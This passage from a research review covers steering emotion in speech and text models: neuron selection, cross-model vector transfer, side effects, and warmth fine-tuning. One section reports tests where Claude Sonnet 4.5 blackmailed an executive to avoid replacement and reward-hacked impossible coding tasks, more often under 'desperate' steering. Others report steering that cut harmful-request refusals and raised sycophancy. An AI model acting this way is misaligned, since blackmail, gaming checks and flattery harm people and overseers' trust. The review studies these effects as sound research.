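For emotion, Zhao and colleagues' voice conversion experiments are the most direct test with new speakers. They used a database in which ten English speakers say the same 350 sentences in neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised voices, and the model converted the neutral recordings.

To find the neurons, the team ran 200 sentences from each of six speakers through the model and kept only the successful conversions. A conversion was successful if an automatic judge detected the requested emotion and the model's own text of its speech had a word error rate of at most 15%. Without this filter, the averages would have included refusals, rewordings and flat-sounding speech. The team then applied the margin rule from the recognition study to at most 50 conversions per emotion and selected 0.5% of the neurons. This method of finding neurons is not label-free,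 because it uses the requested emotion as a label.

The next table shows the effect of amplifying these neurons at α = 1. Each cell in the three middle columns gives two results, the first from emotion2vec, a classifier that works from the sound, and the second from Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger audio-language model. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Emotion match, unsteered | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Word error rate |
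|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 25.1% / 11.9% | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | 19.0% → 29.7% |
| Kimi-Audio | 25.1% / 15.6% | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | 2.8% → 4.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 2.1% / 7.9% | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 2.95% → 2.95% |

(The unsteered figures for Kimi-Audio are averages of the paper's results for the four emotions. The average row in the paper has 15.62 and 7.13, apparently because of a copying error.)

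The abstract reports emotion-specific gains across all three models, but steering had about as little effect on MiniCPM-o as steering random neurons did. One possible reason is that the filter left few examples. emotion2vec classified MiniCPM-o's speech as surprised in 0.07% of its attempts, which would be about one clip in 1,200. But emotion2vec also accepted only 0.13% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's angry clips, and steering towards anger worked well in that model, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

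Both the steered and the unsteered model had been told which emotion to produce, so the experiment measures what steering adds to a prompt. The cross-effects were small. When the model was asked for sadness while its anger neurons were amplified, it sounded sad about as often as before, so the neurons seem to strengthen an emotion the prompt already asks for without overriding the prompt. Amplifying them while asking the model only to repeat the sentence would test whether they can produce an emotion on their own.

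The useful range of steering strength is narrow. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, α = 0.5 added 2.0 points as measured by emotion2vec and 1.1 as measured by Qwen3-Omni, while the word error rate rose only from 19.0% to 20.7%. At α = 2 the gains were 8.9 and 20.7 points, but the error rate reached about 204%, which means the model added many words that weren't in the original. Between α = 1 and α = 2, the gain measured by Qwen3-Omni grew almost sixfold while the one measured by emotion2vec only doubled, perhaps because Qwen3-Omni also responds to emotional words that the model inserted. An automatic naturalness score hardly changed (4.00 to 3.91 out of 5), so the steered model still spoke fluently but said something else.

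The team also asked 20 people to listen to 100 pairs of clips, one steered at α = 1 and one unsteered, and choose the one that better matched the target emotion. They preferred the steered clip 62% of the time and the unsteered one 27% of the time, and were undecided for the rest. The preference for steered clips was highest for happy speech (69%) and lowest for angry speech (54%). This is good evidence that people can hear the shift, but the team didn't ask them whether the words were still right, and at this strength the error rate had risen by more than 10 points.

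When people instead of the automatic judge decided which conversions counted as successes, only about a fifth of the selected neurons were the same. The self-effects were slightly smaller (+3.15 and +2.92), but the word error rate rose by only 5.6 points instead of 10.7. Quite different sets of neurons can evidently have similar effects, and checking the examples by ear seems worth the effort.

For two speakers held out entirely, the gain stayed strong for angry speech, shrank for surprise, dropped noticeably for sadness, and went from modest to roughly zero or slightly negative for happy speech. Two speakers are too few to show how well the neurons would work on new voices in general, and Zhao and colleagues' confidence intervals don't help with this if they reflect only variation between clips. In the recognition study, neurons also carried over only partly from one collection of recordings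 to another. Collecting more clips of the same kind may not help much, since *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that using more than about 50 clips in one language did not improve the search for neurons that work in other languages.

### From recognising to expressing an emotion

Both of the team's speech studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Kimi-Audio, but neither used the neurons found for one task to steer the other. The neurons' locations suggest that the two sets differ somewhat. In Kimi-Audio, the voice-conversion neurons were mostly in layers 19 to 22, where the recognition study also found a cluster, with another peak at layer 26. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they were mostly in layers 11 to 15, where the recognition study found no cluster. Repeating the search in the part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that turns the language model's output into sound produced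 almost no effect, so the emotion seems to be determined before that stage.

A more direct test, in text, found that a direction learned from a model's reading can also change its writing. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) built an emotion direction from Mistral-7B's activations as it read angry and joyful messages, then added the direction while the model wrote. The writing's score was a classifier's probability of anger minus its probability of joy. This score was −0.51 without steering, −0.87 at a steering strength of α = −5, and +0.30 at α = 5. A random direction moved it by only 0.12, towards joy.

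That doesn't contradict Arad and colleagues, who found that many SAE features detect a concept without producing it, because an average over many examples can include parts that affect the output as well as parts that only respond to the input. Anger and joy are also an easy pair, since any direction from unpleasant to pleasant would separate them. The test doesn't show whether a reading direction could make the model sound angry instead of afraid. The steering strength is also a concern, because at α = 5 even a random direction cut Mistral's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 64% to 14%.

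### From one model to another

Activations in different models have different lengths and no common coordinates, so an engineer can't copy a vector across. Kim and Han get round this with 300 ordinary prompts, which they call anchors. In each source model, they compute the cosine similarity between the behaviour's direction and the activation for each anchor, after subtracting the average anchor activation. This gives 300 numbers that mean the same thing in every model. They average the numbers over the source models and use them as weights in the new one:

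v = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀

Here a₁ is the new model's centred activation for the first anchor, rescaled to length 1, and c₁ is how closely the direction matched that anchor in the source models. If the anger direction had a similarity of 0.8 to the first anchor and 0.1 to the second, the first anchor's activation gets eight times as much weight in the new vector.

Kim and Han tested this on Mistral-7B with Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models as sources. The table gives the change in each score between α = −5 and α = 5.

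| Behaviour | Transferred direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger over joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

For emotion, the transferred direction had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. At α = 5 the score was −0.20, so the text was still more joyful than angry, but by a smaller margin. Refusal transferred better. On two other sets of refusal questions, the transferred direction led to more refusals at α = 5 than Mistral's own did.

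The new model needs no labelled examples to build the direction, but the source models used 100 labelled pairs for each behaviour. Kim and Han also seem to have used labels from Mistral to choose its layer, since they picked each model's layer by how well its own labelled directions matched those of the other models. This probably matters little, because using the same relative depth in every model worked about as well for detecting behaviours.

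The method's results also depend on the models. In the shared coordinates, the emotion directions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.91 with one another, but only 0.23 to 0.27 with Gemma's. Emotion was the hardest behaviour to detect in a new model. Its average AUROC was 0.77 when Gemma was left out, compared with 0.95 across all ten behaviours.

Other methods of transferring vectors between models give equally uneven results. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) maps one model's activations onto another's, and its best-preserved vectors scored an average of 5.6 points lower on faithfulness than vectors built in the new model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports much larger losses between two sizes of the same model. In a test of steering between languages, Gemma-2-2B's own vectors succeeded 31% of the time for Bulgarian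 and 42% for Czech, while vectors transferred from Gemma-2-9B succeeded only 1% and 2% of the time. Languages that are common in the training data transferred better, which suggests that two models' representations are most similar for content that appeared often in both models' training.

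## What else changes when a behaviour is steered

A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour and still be a poor control, because it may change other things too. Earlier examples include the extra words a speech model adds when its emotion neurons are amplified too far, and the eleven losses that SteerScope averages into one score. Most side effects occur because behaviours share internal units or because the steering is too strong.

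### Overlapping directions and oversized pushes

Let v be a steering vector and u the direction for some other behaviour, both of length 1. The amount of u in the hidden state is the dot product u · h, and after steering it is:

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

If two vectors u and v of length 1 have a cosine similarity u · v of 0.3, moving the hidden state 10 units along v also moves it 3 units along u. Suppose v = (1, 0) stands for sympathy and u = (0.3, 0.954) for agreeing with the user. Steering the hidden state (2, 1) by 10 units along v gives (12, 1), and its component along u rises from about 1.55 to 4.55.

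An engineer who knows u can avoid this by steering along v − 0.3u instead. Adding ten times that vector moves the hidden state 9.1 units along v and none along u. But this protects only the behaviours that the engineer thought to check, and a model may have many thousands of directions.

The overlap has two likely causes. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that has to let some of them overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) suggest superposition as a possible explanation for the side effects they measured, but did not test it. The overlap may also come from the training text. If sympathetic people in that text tend to agree with whoever they are comforting, a model that predicts the text well will link sympathy with agreement.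 Removing this kind of overlap would remove part of what the model has learned about sympathy.

The size of the push matters because the later layers learned their weights on hidden states within a certain range, and outside it effects stop being proportional to α. For example, a gated neuron with a gate value of 2 and an input value of 3 adds six times its output vector. If each unit of steering raises both values by 0.5, one unit raises the multiplier from 6 to 8.75 (2.5 × 3.5). At that rate, ten units would raise it to 33.5, but they actually raise it to 56 (7 × 8). Models normalise the hidden state before this step, which limits the growth, but the neuron still ends up at values it rarely or never reached in training.

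The steering strength helps to tell the two causes of side effects apart. Side effects from overlap are present at low strengths and grow steadily as the strength increases, whereas those from oversized pushes tend to appear suddenly, often as incoherent text.

### Emotion vectors and misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) provides striking evidence of overlap. The researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors during tests of its conduct.

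The team chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, and then over all stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average, the same correction that EmoVec's printed equations seem to need. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the hidden state, so a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector with 5% of that length.

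In one test, the model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. It learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model because the released one showed too many signs of treating the scenario as a test. A second group of tests gave the model programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution can meet. The model can either admit this or cheat by writing code that passes the task's checks without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The table gives the rate of misconduct.

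| Test | Strength | Away from "desperate" | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Towards "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.05 | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating, one task | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cheating, seven tasks | 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs and cheated on the single programming task in 30%.

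These effects are large for such small pushes. Overlap explains them better than damage does, since the steered model still planned and wrote coherently. The stories are a likely source of the overlap, because a vector built from stories about desperate characters probably represents what such characters do as well as how they sound.

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the model's conduct did not follow a simple scale from pleasant to unpleasant emotions. Steering towards nervousness apparently reduced it too, since steering away from nervousness increased it. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, and strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Counting only blackmail would therefore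 make the most extreme settings look safer than they were.

For anyone who steers tone, the cheating results are more worrying than the blackmail results. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, but its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Someone checking only the tone would have concluded that the vector did little.

Steering towards pleasant emotions had unwanted effects too. "Happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when they are wrong, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory as explanations. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings a profound gift.

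Emotion steering also changed the model's stated preferences among activities. The experiment gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess, based on the model's choices between pairs. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The steering strength was 0.5, ten times that of the blackmail test, which may explain some of the shift.

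### Valence, arousal and refusal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They built 27 emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled texts and asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. They then used regression to find the combinations of the vectors' main components that best matched the ratings.

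Steering Llama along the arousal direction changed how often it refused requests. Lower arousal made it refuse more, including on OKTest and XSTest, which check for needless refusals of harmless requests. Higher arousal made it comply more, including with the harmful requests in HarmBench. At the highest strength tested, 0.45, refusals on HarmBench fell from 87% to 5%. But at that strength, between 29% and 71% of the outputs under arousal steering were abnormal text, so the extreme figures mix changed behaviour with breakdown. The results at lower strengths are more informative:

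| Arousal steering, α | Probability that the answer opens with a refusal word | Refusal rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

Random directions moved refusal by only 2 to 3 points at any strength. Accuracy on mathematics stayed within 1% of normal up to a strength of 0.10, and instruction following within 2% up to 0.20. At strengths that leave the model's abilities intact, the shift in refusal is real but modest. Qwen3-14B needed about seven times the strength to produce smaller changes, perhaps because Qwen models have longer hidden states, and it produced almost no abnormal text.

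Arousal also affected sycophancy. On questions about political opinions, Llama matched the user's stated view 78% of the time without steering, 61% at α = −0.30 and 84% at +0.30. This appears to conflict with the results for Claude, in which "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. "Calm" is also pleasant, and steering towards unpleasant valence reduced agreement on the political questions to 47%, so valence may account for some of the difference. The tests also differed, as Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice opinion questions and Anthropic's team used conversations.

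Sun and colleagues attribute the link between emotion and refusal to vocabulary. Refusals rely on a few words, such as "can't" and "sorry", and helpful answers on others, such as "sure" and "here". The two groups of words lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane, so steering along it makes one group more probable. In their tests, 77.1% of Llama's refusals contained "I can't" and none of its compliant answers did.

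The table above fits this explanation, because the refusal rate closely follows the probability of an opening refusal word. Their main causal test is less convincing. They recorded the scores of 21 typical words at the first position of the answer and held those scores fixed for the rest of it. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. But holding a word like "I" at its opening score makes it very likely at every position, which could spoil a refusal by garbling the text. Fixing the random words would not do this if they started with low scores, as they probably did.

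Steering at α = −0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 points normally and by 18 points (from 26.0% to 44.0%) with the scores of these words frozen, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that freezing them makes the steering effect collapse. The frozen scores already included the effect of steering on the first word, so the test can't separate the effect of the scores from that of steering. In another test, silencing the 500 neurons that most directly promote refusal words reduced refusals by only about 5%. Vocabulary is probably part of the mechanism, and Sun and colleagues don't claim it is the whole mechanism.

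### Political answers and other social behaviour

Emotion steering can also change opinions that have no obvious link to emotion. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*) gave emotion-steered models the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that helps German voters compare their views with those of the parties. In Mistral-7B, pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and unpleasant ones moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so an audit of only the recommended party would have missed the shift.

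The result comes from one model, Mistral. Qwen-2.5-7B gave a fixed answer to 89% of the questionnaire's statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, which left little for steering to change. The team also built a vector for moral reasoning, which contrasted judging acts by rules with judging them by consequences. In Mistral, this vector worked on moral dilemmas but did not change the political answers, so not every vector about values causes the political shift in that model.

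Siu and colleagues measured side effects across a wider range of behaviour, in work they presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They steered three small models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less social bias, using five methods, and then tested each steered model on nine areas of conduct with 18 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement. If d₁ to dₙ are the changes in the scores on the n datasets outside the target area, then:

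entanglement = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10 points. Entanglement includes improvements, unlike SteerScope's combined score, which measures loss of quality.

Steering barely changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. In these areas entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models. The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers up to 28% to the left in one model and up to 25% to the right in another.

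Much of the damage was avoidable. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changed the model's predictions on everyday requests. Without this filter, steering often worked better on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Another remedy is steering only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts that need it. For refusal, this kept the full effect while holding entanglement close to the level seen with the filter. It worked badly for bias because questions that test for bias look much like everyday requests, so steering switched on too often.

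### The cost in accuracy

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that reasoning survives steering. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written request, such as "be funny", into changes to several SAE features. Two Llama models answered 171 exam questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, under 14 such requests. The models had to write out their reasoning, and an AI judge scored it for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

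| Model | Measure | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| | Coherence (1–5) | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Behaviour (0–5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| | Coherence (1–5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Behaviour (0–5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

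Accuracy fell most for the requests furthest from the usual style of an exam answer. Steering also raised the behaviour score most for these requests, from about 1 to between 4 and 5. Asking the smaller model to be emotional through Auto Steer cut its accuracy to 33.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options, while asking it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%.

Some of the lost accuracy doesn't reflect lost knowledge, because answers without the required answer tag were counted as wrong, and missing tags went together with incoherent text. The results probably differ from Siu and colleagues' because of steering strength and answer length. Siu and colleagues filtered out settings that disturbed ordinary output, and two of their three reasoning tests needed only a short answer, whereas Auto Steer's disruption could build up over a whole chain of reasoning.

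The disruption also doesn't depend much on what the feature means. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying a refusal feature lowered scores on several standard benchmarks, and so did amplifying an unrelated philosophy feature. Sprejer and colleagues call the trade-off between control and capability fundamental, but their data support only the narrower claim that it is severe for one tool at the strengths set by that tool.

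### Predicting which features will spill over

If some features steer more cleanly than others, engineers would like to know which before running a large test. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this from cheap measurements of the feature itself. The reasoning extends the example with the cosine of 0.3 to later layers. For a small push along the steered feature's decoder direction d, the change in some later feature j is approximately:

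change in feature j ≈ α (sⱼ · d)

Here sⱼ is the direction in the hidden state to which feature j is most sensitive. A decoder direction that overlaps with many of these directions will disturb many later features.

Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured stability and spillover. Stability is how consistently the push changes next-token scores in the same direction across texts, with a maximum of 1. Spillover is the number of later features that move, relative to the size of the effect. Duan used a regression to predict both from statistics such as how close the feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours and how strongly it promotes particular tokens. The predictions beat simple baselines in every model. For the raw count of disturbed features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B.

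The practical test was to rank unseen features, pick those predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy, and steer both on new texts.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Spillover, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

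(An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be chance.)

In Llama, screening reduced spillover by about a quarter, but a stability of 0.22 means that even the "clean" features had quite different effects from one text to the next. The best single predictor of spillover also differed between models. It was the crowding of decoder directions in GPT-2-small and the size of a feature's direct effect on next-token scores in Llama, so an engineer has to measure real side effects in each new model before relying on a prediction. Duan mostly used a single low strength and counted changes in later features, not in behaviour, so the method suits the overlap problem but can show little about the effects of steering too strongly.

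### Scaling neurons within a budget

Side effects can instead enter the calculation from the start. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, do this for neurons in a method they published in October 2026. CANS, short for Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, multiplies the activation of every feed-forward neuron j by its own factor, 1 + αⱼ. It starts with two numbers for each neuron. The benefit bⱼ is how much scaling the neuron up raises the probability of chosen words, such as "unethical" in a refusal. The cost cⱼ is how much scaling it disturbs the model's predictions on general text. CANS then solves:

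maximise b₁α₁ + b₂α₂ + …, subject to ½(c₁α₁² + c₂α₂² + …) ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the total disturbance. The solution gives each neuron a change in proportion to its benefit divided by its cost:

αⱼ = k · bⱼ / cⱼ

The constant k is as large as the budget allows. A neuron with a benefit of 2 and a harm of 4 has a ratio of 0.5, while one with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.5 has a ratio of 2. CANS therefore changes the second neuron four times as much, although its benefit is half as large. The calculation ignores interactions between neurons, which would take too much memory to store.

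Measuring the side effects of scaling requires no labels, because the method only compares the model's predictions before and after, but measuring the benefits does require them. For refusals, a word list picks out the key phrases. For toxic and false statements, classifiers sort the model's answers and another language model marks the relevant words. Because the scaling factors are the same for every input, engineers can multiply them into the weights once and run the model without extra computation. In practice, the result then differs from a small fine-tune only in how the weight changes were found.

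The team compared CANS with LoRA fine-tuning, an ordinary contrast vector and a version of their own method that ignores cost. Each cell below gives the rate of unwanted behaviour, then average capability over tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, both in percent.

| Method | Harmful compliance, Llama-3-8B | Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful compliance, Qwen3-4B | Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | False answers, Qwen3-4B |
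|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.0 / 68.9 | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 73.1 | 15.5 / 74.5 | 19.2 / 74.5 | 32.5 / 74.8 |
| LoRA | 2.8 / 65.1 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 28.8 / 73.5 |
| Contrast vector | 14.8 / 60.2 | 34.5 / 35.4 | 14.8 / 70.6 | 14.0 / 65.1 | 19.5 / 75.0 | 31.0 / 75.0 |
| CANS, ignoring cost | 1.3 / 60.3 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 30.0 / 74.4 |
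| CANS | 1.0 / 65.3 | 16.5 / 37.9 | 0.8 / 73.0 | 1.8 / 73.4 | 1.0 / 75.0 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

Accounting for side effects clearly helps. CANS kept more capability than the version that ignores them in all six columns, with about the same control or better. Its advantage over LoRA is smaller than it looks, because each steering result is the strongest from a range of strengths, while the LoRA results come from one fixed checkpoint per task. On harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, CANS and LoRA lost about the same amount of capability. The fall in false answers to 0.8% may be partly evasion, because the answers CANS learned to promote included "I don't know", and a model that says this more often will make fewer false statements.

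The capability tests leave out sycophancy, political answers and moral judgement, the areas in which Siu and colleagues found the largest side effects. CANS also depends on marking the words that carry a behaviour, which suits refusals better than it would a warm tone, because tone is spread over the whole answer.

### Warmth from training and prompts

Changing a model's emotional tone by fine-tuning, rather than by steering its activations, also has side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, using LoRA for the open models.

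The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, and by 7.4 overall after adjusting for model and task. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief.

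The problem hardly showed on ordinary benchmarks. The warm models did as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Siu and colleagues found the same pattern with steering, which changed social behaviour but left reasoning largely intact.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not always make models less accurate. But because this control sometimes improved accuracy, it isn't neutral and could hide some harm from the data itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), an October follow-up, supports this concern. In its controls on the same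 data, much of the decline came from the shift to a different kind of conversation, not from the warm rewriting. It still found that using reinforcement learning to reward empathy improved empathy and weakened factual recall. Warmth probably does some harm, but less than the first study suggests.

Findings on safety also conflict. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in refusals, perhaps because they used a different set of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang suspect the training data is the cause. To separate warmth from giving in, they propose rewriting the data so that users are disagreeable while the assistant stays warm and calms them down.

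Prompting for warmth did similar but less consistent harm. In the 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to ask two models for the same warm style. When users stated wrong beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

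Prompting against sycophancy can have the opposite side effect, making models less attentive to users' feelings. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them failed more often to acknowledge the user's feelings. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from warm emotions also made it less sycophantic but harsher, so the trade-off probably comes from how models link warmth with agreement, not from the method of control. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that asked for accuracy and explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four models worse at acknowledging feelings.

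## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared on emotional tone

AxBench found that prompting worked far better than simple steering vectors on general concepts, and SteerScope found no steering method that beat a good prompt without extra side effects. The results could differ for emotional tone because it is a broad goal, and Xu and colleagues found that a trained vector matched a prompt on goals of that kind. Tone also runs through a whole answer, which suits steering applied at every token.

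Few studies directly compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on emotional tone. Yong and colleagues compared EmoVec only with the unsteered model. In the February 2025 version of *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues also compared their method only with the unsteered model, so their results can't show that emotion vectors beat a prompt or a fine-tuned model. They scored the answers with a general text classifier, bart-large-mnli, and with GPT-4o-mini. The answers kept to the topic less well when they doubled the steering strength. Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2025) object that the team never validated GPT-4o-mini's scores.

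### Tracing an emotion circuit

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (October 2025; ICML 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to beat prompting. Its researchers looked for the neurons and attention heads that produce each of six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B. (Each layer has several attention heads, which weigh the earlier tokens separately and in parallel.) They call the parts that produce an emotion its circuit.

The researchers began with a dataset of 480 short events. GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 neutral everyday scenarios, such as handing in a weekly report, and gave each a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. Its instructions banned emotion words, so any emotion had to come from what happened. The model being studied then replied to every event six times, each time under a one-line instruction such as "Always reply in anger." GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the emotion. For the replies that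 matched, the researchers kept the activations at the last token before the reply began.

For each event they subtracted the average over the six emotions, which cancels what the event itself contributes. Averaging the remainders over all events gave one direction v per emotion at each layer. To rank neurons, they measured how far each one moves the hidden state along that direction:

contribution = g · x · (w · v)

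The neuron's full activation is g · x, and its output vector is w. If g · x is 6 and w · v is 0.1, the neuron contributes 0.6, while a neuron with values of 2 and 0.5 contributes 1 and ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues rank neurons by g alone, which leaves this direction out. The researchers set the heads to zero one at a time and measured how much this reduced the hidden state's component along v.

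In Llama, zeroing the top two to four neurons in every layer removed much of the emotion signal, and zeroing more added little. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The evidence that specific heads carry the signal is weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, the second model. Zeroing one random head per layer reduced the signal by 129 units, more than zeroing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Zeroing ten random heads per layer reduced it about three-quarters as much as zeroing ten selected heads. Many heads in that model seem to carry the emotion signal along with other information.

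In the last step, the researchers joined the neurons and attention heads into a circuit. They nudged the hidden state after each attention and feed-forward update and measured how far the final hidden state moved towards the emotion. They allotted 560 neurons and heads to each emotion, with a minimum number for every update and the rest divided in proportion to those measurements. To steer the model without the emotion instruction, they added the average change that the instruction had caused in each chosen neuron and head to that neuron or head at the last token of the prompt.

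### What the 99.65% beat

On 480 new events, the circuits made Llama express the requested emotion in 99.65% of replies. The comparison has two baselines, the one-line instruction and a steering vector. The vector used the same directions v at layers 11 to 20:

h′ = h + 8 · RMS(h) · v

RMS(h) is the typical size of an entry in the hidden state. Llama-3.2-3B's hidden state has 3,072 entries, so this push is about 14% of the length of the state vector at each of the ten layers.

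| Emotion | Llama: prompt | Llama: vector | Llama: circuit | Qwen: prompt | Qwen: vector | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Sadness | 99.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Happiness | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Fear | 99.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Surprise | 97.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
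| Disgust | 99.4% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100.0% |
| Average | 99.0% | 91.2% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

On Llama, the circuits failed about 10 times in 2,880 replies, compared with about 30 for the prompt. The difference is probably more than chance, but a yes-or-no judge could easily make 20 mistakes, and a one-line prompt already passes this test 99% of the time, which leaves little room for another method to do better. The circuits' lead over the vector is real, though 155 of the vector's 253 failures came from surprise.

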